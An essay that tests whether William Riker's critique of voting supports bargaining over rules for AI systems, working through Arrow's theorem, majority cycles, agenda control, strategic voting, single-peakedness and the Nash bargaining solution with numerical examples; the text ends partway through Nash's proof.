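# Scepticism about the popular will as an argument for bargaining over voting on AI rules

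## Riker's case against the popular will and how it becomes a case for bargaining

Social choice theory is the study of methods for turning many people's preferences into one collective decision. Mathematicians have known since the eighteenth century that voting, the most familiar of these methods, can produce odd results when voters face three or more options. The American political scientist William Riker (1920–1993) used these oddities in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) to argue that nobody can infer the will of the people from the result of a vote. The book won many followers and some fierce critics, and scholars still dispute how much of his conclusion follows from the mathematics.

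Companies and governments now write rules for AI systems, such as what a system may do on its own and when it must ask a person first. People disagree about these rules, and some researchers have proposed settling the disagreement by bargaining. In one form, axiomatic bargaining, a designer lists the conditions a fair agreement should satisfy and derives from them a formula that selects the outcome. If Riker was right about voting, his argument seems to support this proposal, but it does so only if bargaining avoids the faults he found in voting.

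### How fair methods give arbitrary results

Seemingly fair ways of counting votes can produce different winners even when no voter changes their mind. Even Gerry Mackie, Riker's most thorough critic, gives a simple example in *Democracy Defended* (2003). A hundred voters rank three candidates, X, Y and Z. Forty rank them X, Y, Z, another 35 rank them Z, Y, X, and the last 25 rank them Y, Z, X. Under plurality rule, X wins with the most first choices, 40. In a runoff between the two leaders, X and Z, Z wins by 60 votes to 40. Under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, Y wins with 125 points against 95 for Z and 80 for X.

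Riker liked a non-political example in which a group of scientists ranked possible trajectories for a spacecraft. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2014) recounts in *Empirical social choice* that analysts applied four voting procedures to the same rankings. Two procedures favoured one set of trajectories and two favoured another, while plurality voting would have picked a third. Riker concluded that even Zeus, knowing every voter's true tastes, could not predict the result without also knowing the voting method.

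His second complaint concerns majority rule itself, and I will use one small example to illustrate it and most of what follows. Three groups of equal size must choose among three rules, A, B and C, for when an AI system may act without human approval. The table gives each group's utility for each outcome, a number for how much the group values it. If the groups adopt no rule, each gets 0, for example because the system stays switched off.

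| Outcome | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 20 | 5 | 6 |
| Rule B | 10 | 12 | 4 |
| Rule C | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Group 1 ranks the three rules A, B, C from best to worst. Group 2 ranks them B, C, A, and group 3 ranks them C, A, B. In head-to-head votes, A beats B with the votes of groups 1 and 3, B beats C with those of groups 1 and 2, and C beats A with those of groups 2 and 3. This is a majority cycle, which Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. There is no Condorcet winner, meaning an option that beats every other option head to head. Whichever rule is adopted, two of the three groups prefer another.

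Committees seldom hold every possible vote. Suppose the groups vote on two rules first and then set the winner against the remaining one:

- If they start with A and B, A wins and then loses to C.
- If they start with B and C, B wins and then loses to A.
- If they start with A and C, C wins and then loses to B.

The rule that enters the voting last always wins, so whoever sets the order also decides the result, which is known as agenda control. It requires no cheating, and it is easy to miss because one of the three pairings never comes to a vote, so voters don't see the cycle.

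Voters can also steer the result. Suppose A meets B and the winner meets C. Group 1 can foresee that C, its worst rule, will win. If it votes for B in the first round, even though it prefers A, B wins that round with group 2's help and then beats C. Group 1 ends up with a utility of 10 instead of 6. Anyone who saw only the votes would think that group 1 preferred B to A. Riker thought that strategic voting and agenda control were everywhere in politics, and that observers usually could not detect them. In a passage that Kurrild-Klitgaard quotes, he wrote that the social choice is sometimes as much "an artifact of morally imperfect methods" as a product of what people want, and that usually we never know for sure when.

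A three-column table proves only that such things can happen. Riker believed they were the normal condition of politics, based on theorems by Kenneth Arrow, Richard McKelvey and others, and on historical cases he collected himself. Mackie has contested those cases one by one.

In *Can Populism Be Defended?*, the political scientist Keith Dowding (2006) explains that by an "arbitrary" result Riker meant one that cannot reflect the true structure of people's preferences, not a random one. Anyone who knows the order of voting can predict exactly how the vote among the three groups will turn out. The result is still arbitrary, because another order with just as good a claim to fairness would have produced a different rule.

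### Populism, liberalism and what Riker kept of democracy

Riker aimed all this at a view he called populism, a term he used in a sense that has little to do with its use in today's newspapers. *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless*, a review by the economist Pierre Lemieux (2021) for the Cato Institute, sets out the two propositions by which Riker defined it: the will of the people ought to be government policy, and the people are free when their wishes are law. Both presuppose a popular will, something the people as a whole want that exists independently of the voting method used to measure it. Riker said that he had once held this view and that it took him some twenty years of thinking about social choice theory to give it up. If there is no popular will, a command to follow it has no content, and Riker called populism "empty" in a passage that opens Ingham (2013), *Social choice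 theory, populism, and popular control*.

A populist could concede that no single voting method is the true one and propose that people choose a decent method in advance and agree to treat its winner as the popular will. Dowding separates this weak form of populism from the strong form, on which the vote gives the one correct representation of people's preferences. Riker used Arrow's theorem against the strong form. He answered the weak form by arguing that, because votes can be manipulated, nobody can tell whether honest votes would have produced the same winner, even when the method is settled. The two replies differ a good deal in strength, because the second rests on what observers can know about actual votes, and evidence about actual votes can therefore weaken it.

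Riker still saw value in elections, but he thought voting was justified only because it lets citizens remove officials. He called this view liberalism, again in a special sense. An election result need not mean anything or match any common view, as long as rulers know they can lose their jobs. Lemieux quotes him calling this "a wholly negative kind of control".

Mackie objects that if results are arbitrary, an official might be thrown out whatever she does, so the threat of removal gives her no reason to behave. He describes Riker's liberalism as the random removal of officials. Dowding answers that arbitrary results are not random ones, and that Riker needs only a modest tendency for good officials to keep their posts more often than bad ones. That seems right, but it is a considerable concession. If results reflect voters' judgement of officials often enough to discipline those officials,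 they carry some information about what voters think, and one may ask why a vote on a policy should carry none.

None of Riker's remedies involves bargaining. In a passage near the end of the book, reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013), he names constitutional limits inherited from the eighteenth century as the main defence against populist excess, and adds that it would help if citizens learned some social choice theory. Lemieux lists the restraints Riker had in mind: regular elections, a two-chamber legislature, decentralised government and, to a lesser degree, independent courts.

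### What a bargaining problem is

The same three groups could negotiate instead of voting. Their bargaining problem would have two parts, a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains all the outcomes the parties could agree on, each written as a list of the utilities they would get. The disagreement point lists what each party gets if they reach no agreement. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, a September 2026 paper, writes the pair as (d, U), where d is the disagreement point and U is the feasible set. A bargaining solution is a formula that selects one or more members of U for every such pair.

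In the example, d is (0, 0, 0). The feasible set contains rule A at (20, 5, 6), rule B at (10, 12, 4) and rule C at (6, 8, 8). If the groups may also agree to draw lots, it contains every weighted average of these points. For example, an even chance of A or C is worth (13, 6.5, 7). Agreement has to be unanimous, so any group can refuse and leave everyone with 0.

A majority vote uses only the order of the numbers in each column, so no vote would change if group 1 valued A at 11 instead of 20. The standard bargaining formulas also use the sizes of the numbers. A majority can impose a rule on the third group, whereas a bargain needs that group's consent.

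Consent matters because Riker's critique makes an exception for near-unanimous agreement. According to Lemieux, he held that voting on what the public interest requires will not reveal it "without substantial unanimity". When everyone agrees, the order of voting makes no difference, and nobody has a reason to vote insincerely. A procedure that ends in unanimous agreement might therefore seem to be the one kind of collective decision that escapes his critique.

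### The argument in steps

Put together, the case for bargaining runs as follows.

1. The results of votes are arbitrary: they depend on the counting method, the agenda and undetected strategic voting as well as on what people want.
2. So the results of votes do not express a popular will.
3. A rule that people adopt by voting has authority only if it expresses a popular will.
4. Bargaining avoids these defects.
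5. So people should set the rules of AI systems by bargaining.

Step 1 is partly mathematical and partly empirical. Theorems establish whether cycles and manipulation are possible under a given method, but finding out how often they occur requires evidence from laboratory committees, the history of legislatures, ballots and surveys.

Step 2 makes an unstated assumption about what a popular will would be. Dowding points out that Riker starts from Rousseau's idea of a general will, on which citizens vote for what they judge to be the common interest and there is a correct answer. Riker then switches, without argument, to treating votes as merely registering preferences, and his critique applies to this second view. Suppose the three groups were asked which rule would lead to the fewest serious accidents. That question has an answer, and a majority might be fairly good at finding it even if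 the same people's preferences would cycle. How far Riker's critique applies to AI rules is a matter for philosophical argument, and it depends on how much of the disagreement over them is about facts.

Riker would reject step 3 as a claim about elections in general, because he thought elections could be justified without appeal to the popular will. The step seems more plausible as a claim about referendums. Dowding notes that Riker also distinguished liberalism from populism by what people vote on, with liberals choosing representatives and populists choosing policies. A vote among A, B and C is a vote on policy, so the liberal justification does not cover it. But that justification does cover electing officials who write the AI rules and whom voters can later remove, so a consistent follower of Riker who distrusts a referendum on those rules already has this ordinary alternative.

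The argument depends mostly on step 4. Theorems about bargaining formulas and experiments in which people bargain for money both bear on this step. The example already gives some reason to doubt it. All three rules give every group more than 0, so every group would accept any of them over no agreement. None can be ruled out as wasteful either, because each is the best possible outcome for one of the groups. Under unanimity, the groups would adopt some rule, but the requirement doesn't settle which one, and that was the question on which the majorities cycled. The choice has to depend on something else, either a formula or the negotiators' skill and patience.

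Step 5 also requires comparing bargaining with options other than voting. Even if bargaining does better than voting, drawing lots or leaving the matter to officials who can be removed might do better still. The natural evidence for this comparison is proposals for how to govern AI systems, along with philosophical arguments about what gives a rule authority.

### Whether anyone has made this argument

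The five steps are a reconstruction. No writer appears to have argued from Riker's premises to bargaining over AI rules, though people have drawn a range of other conclusions from them. Ingham thinks that the premises, if sound, favour the direct democracy that Riker wanted to discredit. He argues that without a collective will it is hard to say what it means for a representative government to respond to its citizens, while assemblies and referendums can do without the idea. This in effect denies step 3. He also reports that the philosopher Philip Pettit uses related paradoxes to support a republican theory of democracy. Mackie recalls a graduate school acquaintance who told him that Arrow and Riker had shown democracy to be meaningless, and that China therefore needed a paternalistic dictatorship.

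Jeffrey Carroll comes closest to the missing inference in *The Prospects of Populism*, where he argues that a unanimity rule of the kind the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock defended in 1962 avoids Riker's criticisms. Since a bargain consists in unanimous agreement, this supplies much of the reconstructed argument, though not its application to AI. But in their chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock explain that bargaining takes time and resources, that having one person decide for everyone would take the least, and that a group must weigh the effort of reaching unanimity against the harm that decisions made without it can do to its members.

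Those who propose bargaining for AI systems give other reasons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) bases the authority of a standard on fair and impartial agreement, and one test of fairness it suggests is that all stakeholders gain relative to a fair starting position. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs a language model to simulate the deal that everyone affected would reach under ideal conditions, with mutual benefit as the aim. *Bargaining Over Bias*, a 2026 conference paper on fairness settings in AI systems, starts from the complaint that designers nearly always choose those settings alone, so Riker's doubts about majorities play no part in it. David Dalrymple's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* uses a "bargaining solver" to choose among policies. The solver calculates each policy's value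 to each stakeholder and selects an outcome that cannot be improved for anyone without making someone else worse off.

AI researchers who do start from the paradoxes of social choice need not conclude in favour of bargaining. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, cites the impossibility theorems as a reason to doubt that a formula for aggregating opinions can settle which values an AI system should follow. Gabriel then describes a democratic alternative in which citizens arrive at principles through voting and discussion. He sees an advantage over a formula in that people have actively endorsed the result.

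## What the theorems prove about voting

Voting methods can disagree even when majorities do not cycle. Mackie's hundred-voter example also works with nine voters: four rank the candidates X, Y, Z, three rank them Z, Y, X, and two rank them Y, Z, X. Plurality rule still elects X, a runoff still elects Z, and the Borda count still elects Y, with 11 points against 8 each for X and Z. Y beats X by five votes to four and Z by six to three, so Y is the Condorcet winner, but plurality rule and the runoff, both widely used, elect someone else.

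A defender of the popular will can easily reply that plurality rule and the runoff are poor methods. Plurality rule counts only first choices, and here it elects the candidate whom five of the nine voters rank last. The runoff eliminates Y for having few first choices, although every voter ranks Y first or second. Majority comparison and the Borda count use more of each ballot, and both elect Y. To defeat this reply, Riker needed a result that covered every method, and he took it from Kenneth Arrow.

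### Arrow's theorem

Arrow, an economist, worked out his theorem as a graduate student and published a book on it in 1951. Earlier writers had examined voting methods one at a time. Arrow wrote down conditions that a reasonable method should meet and asked which methods meet them. A method, in his sense, takes each person's ranking of the options, possibly with ties, and returns one ranking for society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form:

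- Unrestricted domain: the method returns a result for every combination of individual rankings. Three options have 13 possible rankings, counting ties, so three voters can produce 2,197 combinations.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences society always shares, whatever the others want.
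- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: society's ranking of x against y depends only on how individuals rank x against y. If every voter keeps the same view of that pair, society's ranking of the pair stays the same, whatever happens to opinions about z.

Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. Majority voting violates the social ordering condition, as the example of three groups choosing among rules A, B and C shows. The Borda count and plurality rule violate independence.

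In the proof, a set of voters is decisive for x over y if society ranks x above y whenever these voters do and everyone else ranks y above x. A set that is decisive over one pair is decisive over every pair. Suppose S is decisive for x over y, its members rank the options x, y, z, and everyone else ranks them y, z, x. Society ranks x above y because S is decisive, and y above z because everybody does, so it must rank x above z to avoid a cycle. Only the members of S prefer x to z. By independence, society's ranking of x and z does not depend on opinions about y, so S is also decisive for x over z. The same reasoning extends to the remaining pairs.

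The next step uses the three groups' rankings (ABC, BCA and CAB) to shrink the decisive set from two groups to one. Suppose groups 1 and 3 together are decisive. Both prefer A to B and group 2 does not, so society ranks A above B. Only group 3 prefers C to B. If society ranks C above B, group 3 is decisive by itself. If it does not, B ranks at least level with C, and since A ranks above B, A also ranks above C. Only group 1 prefers A to C, so group 1 is then decisive by itself.

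Under weak Pareto, the set of all voters is decisive. Splitting a decisive set in two and repeating the argument, with any voters outside the set in the place of group 2, gives a smaller decisive set. The splitting can continue until only one voter is left, and one more step of the same kind shows that this voter prevails whether or not the others object.

The argument here relies mainly on independence, because without it a win for group 3 on C against B under one set of rankings would imply nothing about the result under any other set.

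### Giving up another condition

Riker's critics could try to avoid his conclusion by dropping one of the other conditions. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that a society is not a person, so nobody should expect its preferences to form a consistent ranking. Arrow answered that consistency matters because it makes the final choice independent of the path people take to reach it. In the votes on A, B and C, the final choice depends on that path.

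The philosopher Allan Gibbard worked out which methods satisfy Arrow's other conditions if society's strict preferences must be consistent but its ties need not be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the only such methods are "liberum veto oligarchies". Society adopts a strict preference whenever all the members of a particular set of people, the oligarchs, share it, and never adopts one that any oligarch opposes. If all three groups are oligarchs, A, B and C tie, so relaxing the consistency requirement in this way leaves open the same choice that requiring unanimous agreement does.

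Weakening the Pareto condition helps even less. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) cites a result by Murakami and Wilson that, with the condition weakened, the voting method has either a dictator or an "inverse dictator", a person whose strict preferences society always reverses. The paper concludes that anyone who wants to leave "the landscape of impossibility theorems" while still allowing every combination of rankings has to weaken independence.

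### The dispute over independence

Independence rules out even the Borda count. Suppose the four supporters of X among the nine voters change their minds about the other two candidates and now rank the three X, Z, Y. No voter has changed their opinion of X against Y, yet Y's Borda score falls from 11 to 7 while X's stays at 8. X now finishes above Y, and Z wins with 12.

Plurality rule violates the condition in a way that most people would call a fault. When the three supporters of Z rank Z first, X wins and Y comes third. If they moved Z to the bottom of their ballots and still ranked Y above X, Y would have five first choices and would beat X. The Harvard economist Eric Maskin regards preventing such vote splitting as a compelling reason to want independence, but he argues in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024) that the condition is stricter than this purpose requires.

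The Borda count violates Arrow's independence condition but meets the other four. It turns any set of individual rankings into a coherent ranking of the options, and nobody dictates the result. A populist could therefore say that the Borda ranking is the popular will. Arrow's theorem counts against this only if a genuine popular will must satisfy independence, as Riker's argument requires. That is a claim about what "popular will" means, and the mathematics gives no support for it.

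Mackie thinks the claim relies on two senses of "irrelevant". In the American presidential election of 2000, voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln had no bearing on whether they collectively preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, because Lincoln was not a candidate. Ralph Nader was a candidate, but Arrow's independence condition excludes opinions about him too. Arrow gave two reasons for the condition. The first was that if a candidate dies after the poll, the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. Several writers have replied that here a candidate becomes unavailable while everyone's rankings stay the same, whereas Arrow's condition compares different sets of rankings. Arrow's second reason was that nobody can observe preferences about unavailable options. But anyone who could observe voters' preferences about Gore could also observe their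 preferences about Nader. Mackie (2006), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory By Democratic Theory*, adds that almost all the subjects in experiments by Davies and colleagues rejected the condition in concrete cases.

Maskin explains what information a voting rule must ignore to satisfy independence. Suppose 45 of 100 voters rank three options x, z, y and the other 55 rank them y, x, z. With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, x gets 245 points and y gets 210. If the 45 change their ranking to x, y, z, they still prefer x to y, but y rises to 255 points and beats x. Maskin thinks this change is reasonable because a voter who places z between x and y probably sees a larger gap between them than one who places them next to each other. For example, if a voter's utilities for three options are 10, 6 and 0, the top and bottom options differ by 10, while neighbours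 differ by only 4 or 6.

Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition. Society's ranking of x and y must stay the same if every voter keeps the two in the same order with the same number of options between them. Plurality rule and runoffs fail even this test, since both allow vote splitting. Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only method that passes it and meets a few mild requirements, such as treating all voters alike and all options alike. His proof assumes a continuum of voters, and *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite numbers of voters with one new axiom. The mild requirements matter, though. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) examines other methods under the weaker condition.

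This seems to favour the populist, but Riker's side can draw on Maskin's own example. In its first version, 55 per cent of voters put y first, yet the Borda count elects x. Many people would say that a majority's first choice ought to win. Dowding concedes to Mackie that Arrow's independence condition may not be "substantively rational", but replies that no method, including the Borda count, is obviously superior to the rest. He also holds that observers need independence to interpret and predict results. If society's ranking of X and Y shifts with opinions about Z, someone who learns only that X finished above Y cannot tell how people compare the two.

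Dowding's concession seems to me the more important part of this exchange. If a voting method need not satisfy independence, Arrow's theorem no longer proves that there is no popular will. Riker can still make the more modest point that several defensible methods exist and sometimes pick different winners. How much this damages populism depends on how often the winners differ.

Other ways around Arrow's theorem ask voters for more than a ranking. If voters grade each option as, say, good, acceptable or poor, society can rank the options by their median grades, and this method meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. Arrow accepted in a 2012 interview that his theorem did not cover this way of voting. But the method avoids the impossibility only if voters mean the same thing by "good". If their standards can differ without limit, a closely related impossibility result applies.

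Numerical utilities raise the same difficulty. The economist Amartya Sen showed that they do not remove the impossibility unless one can also compare one person's utility with another's. The table of utilities for rules A, B and C is therefore no escape in itself, and a formula that uses such a table has to get past Arrow's conditions in some other way. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* does so with small changes to them, including a weaker independence condition. (John Nash's bargaining theory contains an axiom that often goes by the same name as Arrow's, but it is a different condition.)

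### Chains of majority votes

Arrow's theorem leaves open how badly majority voting itself can fail. The theorems that impressed Riker most concern decisions with more than one issue. They represent each option as a point in a space with one dimension for each issue. In the simplest version, every voter has a favourite point and prefers whichever of two proposals is closer to it.

In 1967 Charles Plott worked out the conditions under which such a space contains a point that no other point can defeat. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) expresses his result through median lines, which have no more than half of the voters' favourite points on either side. With an odd number of voters in two dimensions, a point is unbeaten if and only if every median line passes through it. If five voters' favourite points are arranged like the dots on the five-face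 of a die, the central point is unbeaten, because the corner points pair off on opposite sides of it. If one corner point moves slightly off the diagonal, some line through the centre has three points on one side of it, and a small step towards those three beats the centre. Almost no arrangement of voters has the symmetry needed, so almost every arrangement lacks an unbeaten point.

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that a chain of proposals, each of which beats the one before it by a majority, can then lead from any point in the space to any other. His proof assumed that voters prefer proposals closer to their ideal point, and Norman Schofield extended the result to a wider class of preferences in 1978. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, showed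 that it generally holds for almost any two points if voters' utilities are continuous and no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Someone who controls the agenda could even reach an outcome that every voter likes less than some alternative.

Suppose the three groups set two numbers instead of choosing from three rules. The first is how many thousand dollars an AI system may spend in a day without approval, and the second is how many hours it may run between human checks. Group 1 wants (5, 5), group 2 wants (15, 5) and group 3 wants (5, 15). The rule in force is (8, 8). The table shows a short chain of proposals and how far each one is from each group's favourite point. Groups prefer closer proposals.

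| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Groups that prefer it to the proposal above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 8) | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | |
| (11, 11) | 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 2 and 3 |
| (11, 0) | 7.8 | 6.4 | 16.2 | 1 and 2 |
| (0, 0) | 7.1 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 1 and 3 |

Three majority votes have taken the groups from a moderate rule to (0, 0), which bars the system from spending anything or running. All three groups prefer (8, 8) to that rule.

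The agenda setter finds each proposal by drawing a line through the favourite points of two groups. Both groups are as far from the current rule as from its mirror image across the line, so both will vote for a proposal slightly short of the mirror image. By choosing a different pair each time, the setter can push the outcome further and further out.

### What limits the chains

The setter's success depends on very favourable conditions. Feld and colleagues point out that he must know every voter's preferences, and that voters must turn out for improvements they can hardly notice. Group 3, for example, accepts (0, 0) over (11, 0) for a gain of 0.4 on a distance of 16. Voters must also vote sincerely at each stage without anticipating later votes, and nothing may restrict the number or order of proposals. Under normal parliamentary procedure, the rule in force enters the voting last. The final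 vote would then be between (0, 0) and (8, 8), and (0, 0) would lose unanimously.

The setter also faces a limit on how far each vote can move the outcome. Feld and colleagues describe this limit using the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. A single majority vote can move the outcome away from the yolk's centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. With three voters, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle formed by their favourite points. In the example, its radius is about 2.9 and its centre is almost exactly at (8, 8), so no vote can move the outcome more than about 5.9 further from that centre. If the yolk is small, a setter who wants an extreme result needs a long agenda whose proposals jump back and forth across the space. A rule against large jumps makes this harder. In one case that Feld and colleagues work out, the yolk's radius is 1 and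 no proposal may differ from the last by more than 6. At a distance of 30 from the centre, the setter can then move the outcome outward in one vote only a tenth as far as he could without the rule.

Voters who look ahead also limit the setter. Option A covers option B if A beats B, beats everything B beats, and at least ties with everything B ties. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that if voters know the whole agenda in advance and vote with the later rounds in mind, the setter cannot reach any outcome that the rule in force covers. Because every group prefers (8, 8) to (0, 0), any proposal that loses to (0, 0) also loses to (8, 8). So (8, 8) covers (0, 0), and the chain in the table would fail with these voters.

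How reassuring this is depends on the size of the uncovered set, which always lies within four yolk radii of the yolk's centre. Mackie reports calculations in which the set shrinks almost to a central point once there are more than about nine voters with a spread of opinions that is densest in the middle. It is larger in a polarised two-party legislature such as the US Congress, and about as large as the whole collection of favourite points if the voters are dividing a fixed sum of money. It doesn't narrow the original menu, because none of the three rules covers another. A beats B, for example, but A doesn't cover B because C beats A and loses to B. McKelvey's theorem is therefore little threat to groups with many members and a range of moderate opinions, but it is a greater threat to a group made up of three solid blocs.

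Institutions can also stop the cycling. According to study notes on Shepsle's *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979), his answer to McKelvey is to vote on one issue at a time. The groups in the example want daily spending limits of 5, 15 and 5, so a majority settles on 5. They want 5, 5 and 15 hours between checks, so a majority settles on 5 again. The outcome (5, 5) is stable as long as nobody is allowed to reopen both issues at once.

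Suppose groups 1, 2 and 3 favour (5, 5), (15, 5) and (5, 15). Majority votes on each number separately produce (5, 5), which is group 1's favourite, but this result depends on how one divides the issues. Suppose the groups instead vote first on the sum of the two numbers, as a measure of the system's overall freedom, and then on the difference between them. They want sums of 10, 20 and 20, so 20 wins. They want differences of 0, 10 and −10, so 0 wins. The result is now (10, 10), which is equally far from all three favourites. Both procedures are orderly and use majority rule, but the person who defines the issues now has the power that Riker attributed to the person who orders the votes.

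### Insincere votes

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that strategic voting is also unavoidable in principle. Their theorem covers voting methods that always pick a single winner, involve no randomness and accept any ranking from any voter. If at least three options can win under such a method, then either one voter always decides the result or a voter can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking.

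Plurality rule is the most familiar case. Two of the nine voters rank Y first, but they can see that Y will come last and that X, their least favourite, will win. If both vote for Z instead, Z beats X by five votes to four.

The theorem concerns lies by a single voter, and the Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example using the Borda count. Voter 1 ranks four candidates A, B, C, D, and voters 2 and 3 both rank them B, A, C, D. First place earns four points and last place earns one, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If voter 1 instead submits A, C, D, B, then B drops to 9 points and A wins. Borda is said to have replied to this objection that he intended his method for honest people, and medieval advocates of similar methods recommended oaths.

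This manoeuvre requires knowing the other ballots, and it can backfire. If voters 2 and 3 expect it and respond by ranking A last, B and C tie for first place with 9 points each, even though all three voters prefer both A and B to C.

The political scientist Iain McLean defends Arrow's independence condition by arguing that without it "you have gross manipulability". This is a good practical reason to want independence, but it concerns voters' incentives, not whether a popular ranking that violates the condition would be meaningless.

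There are two ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. One is to use chance. A random dictator rule draws one voter by lottery and adopts that voter's favourite, so nobody has a reason to lie. The other is to restrict which rankings can occur.

### When opinions fall on one line

Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, described the most important restriction in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed along a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Black proved that with an odd number of such voters, majority voting never cycles and the median voter's favourite wins. If that favourite is put against any option to its left, the median voter and everyone to the right will vote for the favourite, and together they are a majority. The same argument applies to options on its right.

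The nine voters satisfy Black's condition when the candidates are placed on a line in the order X, Y, Z. Four voters have their peak at X, two at Y and three at Z, so the fifth voter from either end favours Y. Y is the Condorcet winner, which plurality rule and the runoff both failed to elect. The condition therefore gives majority rule a consistent winner, but other methods can still choose a different candidate. It also removes the incentive to lie if the method picks the median of the voters' reported favourites. A voter to the left of the median can move the result only by claiming a favourite to the right of it, which makes the result worse for that voter.

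The three groups' preferences are not single-peaked under any ordering of A, B and C. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, leaves the proof as an exercise. On a line of three options, nobody with single-peaked preferences can rank the middle one last. But group 1 ranks C last, group 2 ranks A last and group 3 ranks B last, so whichever rule goes in the middle, some group ranks it last.

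Black's condition can hold even when people disagree about what is best. If the groups cared only about how much freedom a rule gives an AI system, they could disagree completely about the right amount and still have a stable majority choice. Once they care about a second matter, such as who bears the cost of accidents, the condition usually fails and McKelvey's theorem becomes relevant.

### Possibility and frequency

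These theorems show what can happen. Without an assumption about the voters, no theorem could establish how often real voters hold the rankings that cause trouble.

The best-known assumption is that every ranking is equally likely. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) lists the resulting probabilities. With many voters, a Condorcet winner exists about 91 per cent of the time when there are three options and about 51 per cent when there are ten. But if a large electorate were drawn evenly from the three groups' rankings, majority preferences would almost always cycle, while they would never cycle among an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences. *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy* (Dryzek and List, 2003) accordingly treats the impossibility results as a guide to when democratic decisions are meaningful.

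Riker went further than the theorems allow, at least about manipulation. The economist Bryan Caplan objects in *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy*, a post on his blog Bet On It, that Riker treats the mere possibility of manipulation as if it were a fact. Riker believed that manipulation was frequent, but Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved only that it is possible.

Mackie also objects that even if manipulation could go undetected in any one election, it does not follow that it could go undetected in all elections taken together. Someone who knows that a few results in a hundred are false, but not which ones, still knows a good deal about what voters want. Riker's argument therefore needs evidence that manipulation is both common and hard to detect.

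## How axiomatic bargaining selects an outcome

A year before Arrow's book appeared, Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, applied the same kind of reasoning to negotiation. He set out conditions that an agreement between two rational people should meet. No voting method can meet all of Arrow's conditions, but Nash's conditions pick out exactly one outcome in every bargaining problem of the kind he considered.

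He idealised heavily to get there. His bargainers are equally skilled, know each other's tastes completely and can compare their own desires accurately.

### Utilities that come from lotteries

Nash derived the parties' utilities from their attitudes to risk, a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had developed a few years earlier. Group 1's utilities of 20 for rule A and 10 for rule B therefore mean that it likes getting B for certain as much as a coin toss between A and no agreement. Group 2 values B at 12 and C at 8, so it likes getting C for certain as much as a two-thirds chance of B and a one-third chance of no agreement.

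Utilities, like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, have no natural zero or unit. Nash set the zero by giving "no cooperation" a utility of 0, but each party's unit is still arbitrary. So if rule A has a utility of 20 for group 1 and 5 for group 2, that doesn't show that group 1 gains more from it.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter a few possessions. Under Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill's utility rises by 12 and Jack's by 5. Multiplying all of Jack's utilities by ten would not change the trade.

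### Nash's axioms and his formula

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, states the conditions for any number of parties:

- Efficiency: no other feasible outcome gives one party more without giving another less.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from every party's position, all parties get the same.
- Independence of the scale of utility: changing the unit or the zero of one party's utilities does not change which agreement the solution selects.
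- Independence of unchosen options: if the feasible set shrinks but the selected outcome is still available, the solution still selects it.

Only the Nash solution satisfies all four axioms. It is the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. If the three rules are the only options, the product is 20 × 5 × 6 = 600 for A, 480 for B and 384 for C, so the Nash solution is A.

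The axioms assume that the parties may also agree on lotteries. Every lottery over the three rules is then efficient. If group 1's utilities are multiplied by 5, group 2's by 12 and group 3's by 17, every rule and every lottery has a total of 262, so switching between lotteries cannot help one group without hurting another. The product of the groups' expected utilities is largest, at about 652, for a lottery with a 68 per cent chance of A and a 32 per cent chance of B, which gives the groups expected utilities of about 16.8, 7.2 and 5.4.

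The same numbers illustrate Nash's short proof that the other axioms force this choice. Scale independence allows us to divide each group's utilities by what the group gets from the 68–32 lottery, so that this lottery is now worth (1, 1, 1). The three rescaled utilities add up to 3 for A, 3 for B and about 2.95 for C, so no lottery over the rules has a total above 3. This limit follows from (1, 1, 1) having the largest product, because if some feasible point had a total above 3, mixing a small chance of it into (1, 1, 1) would produce a product above 1.

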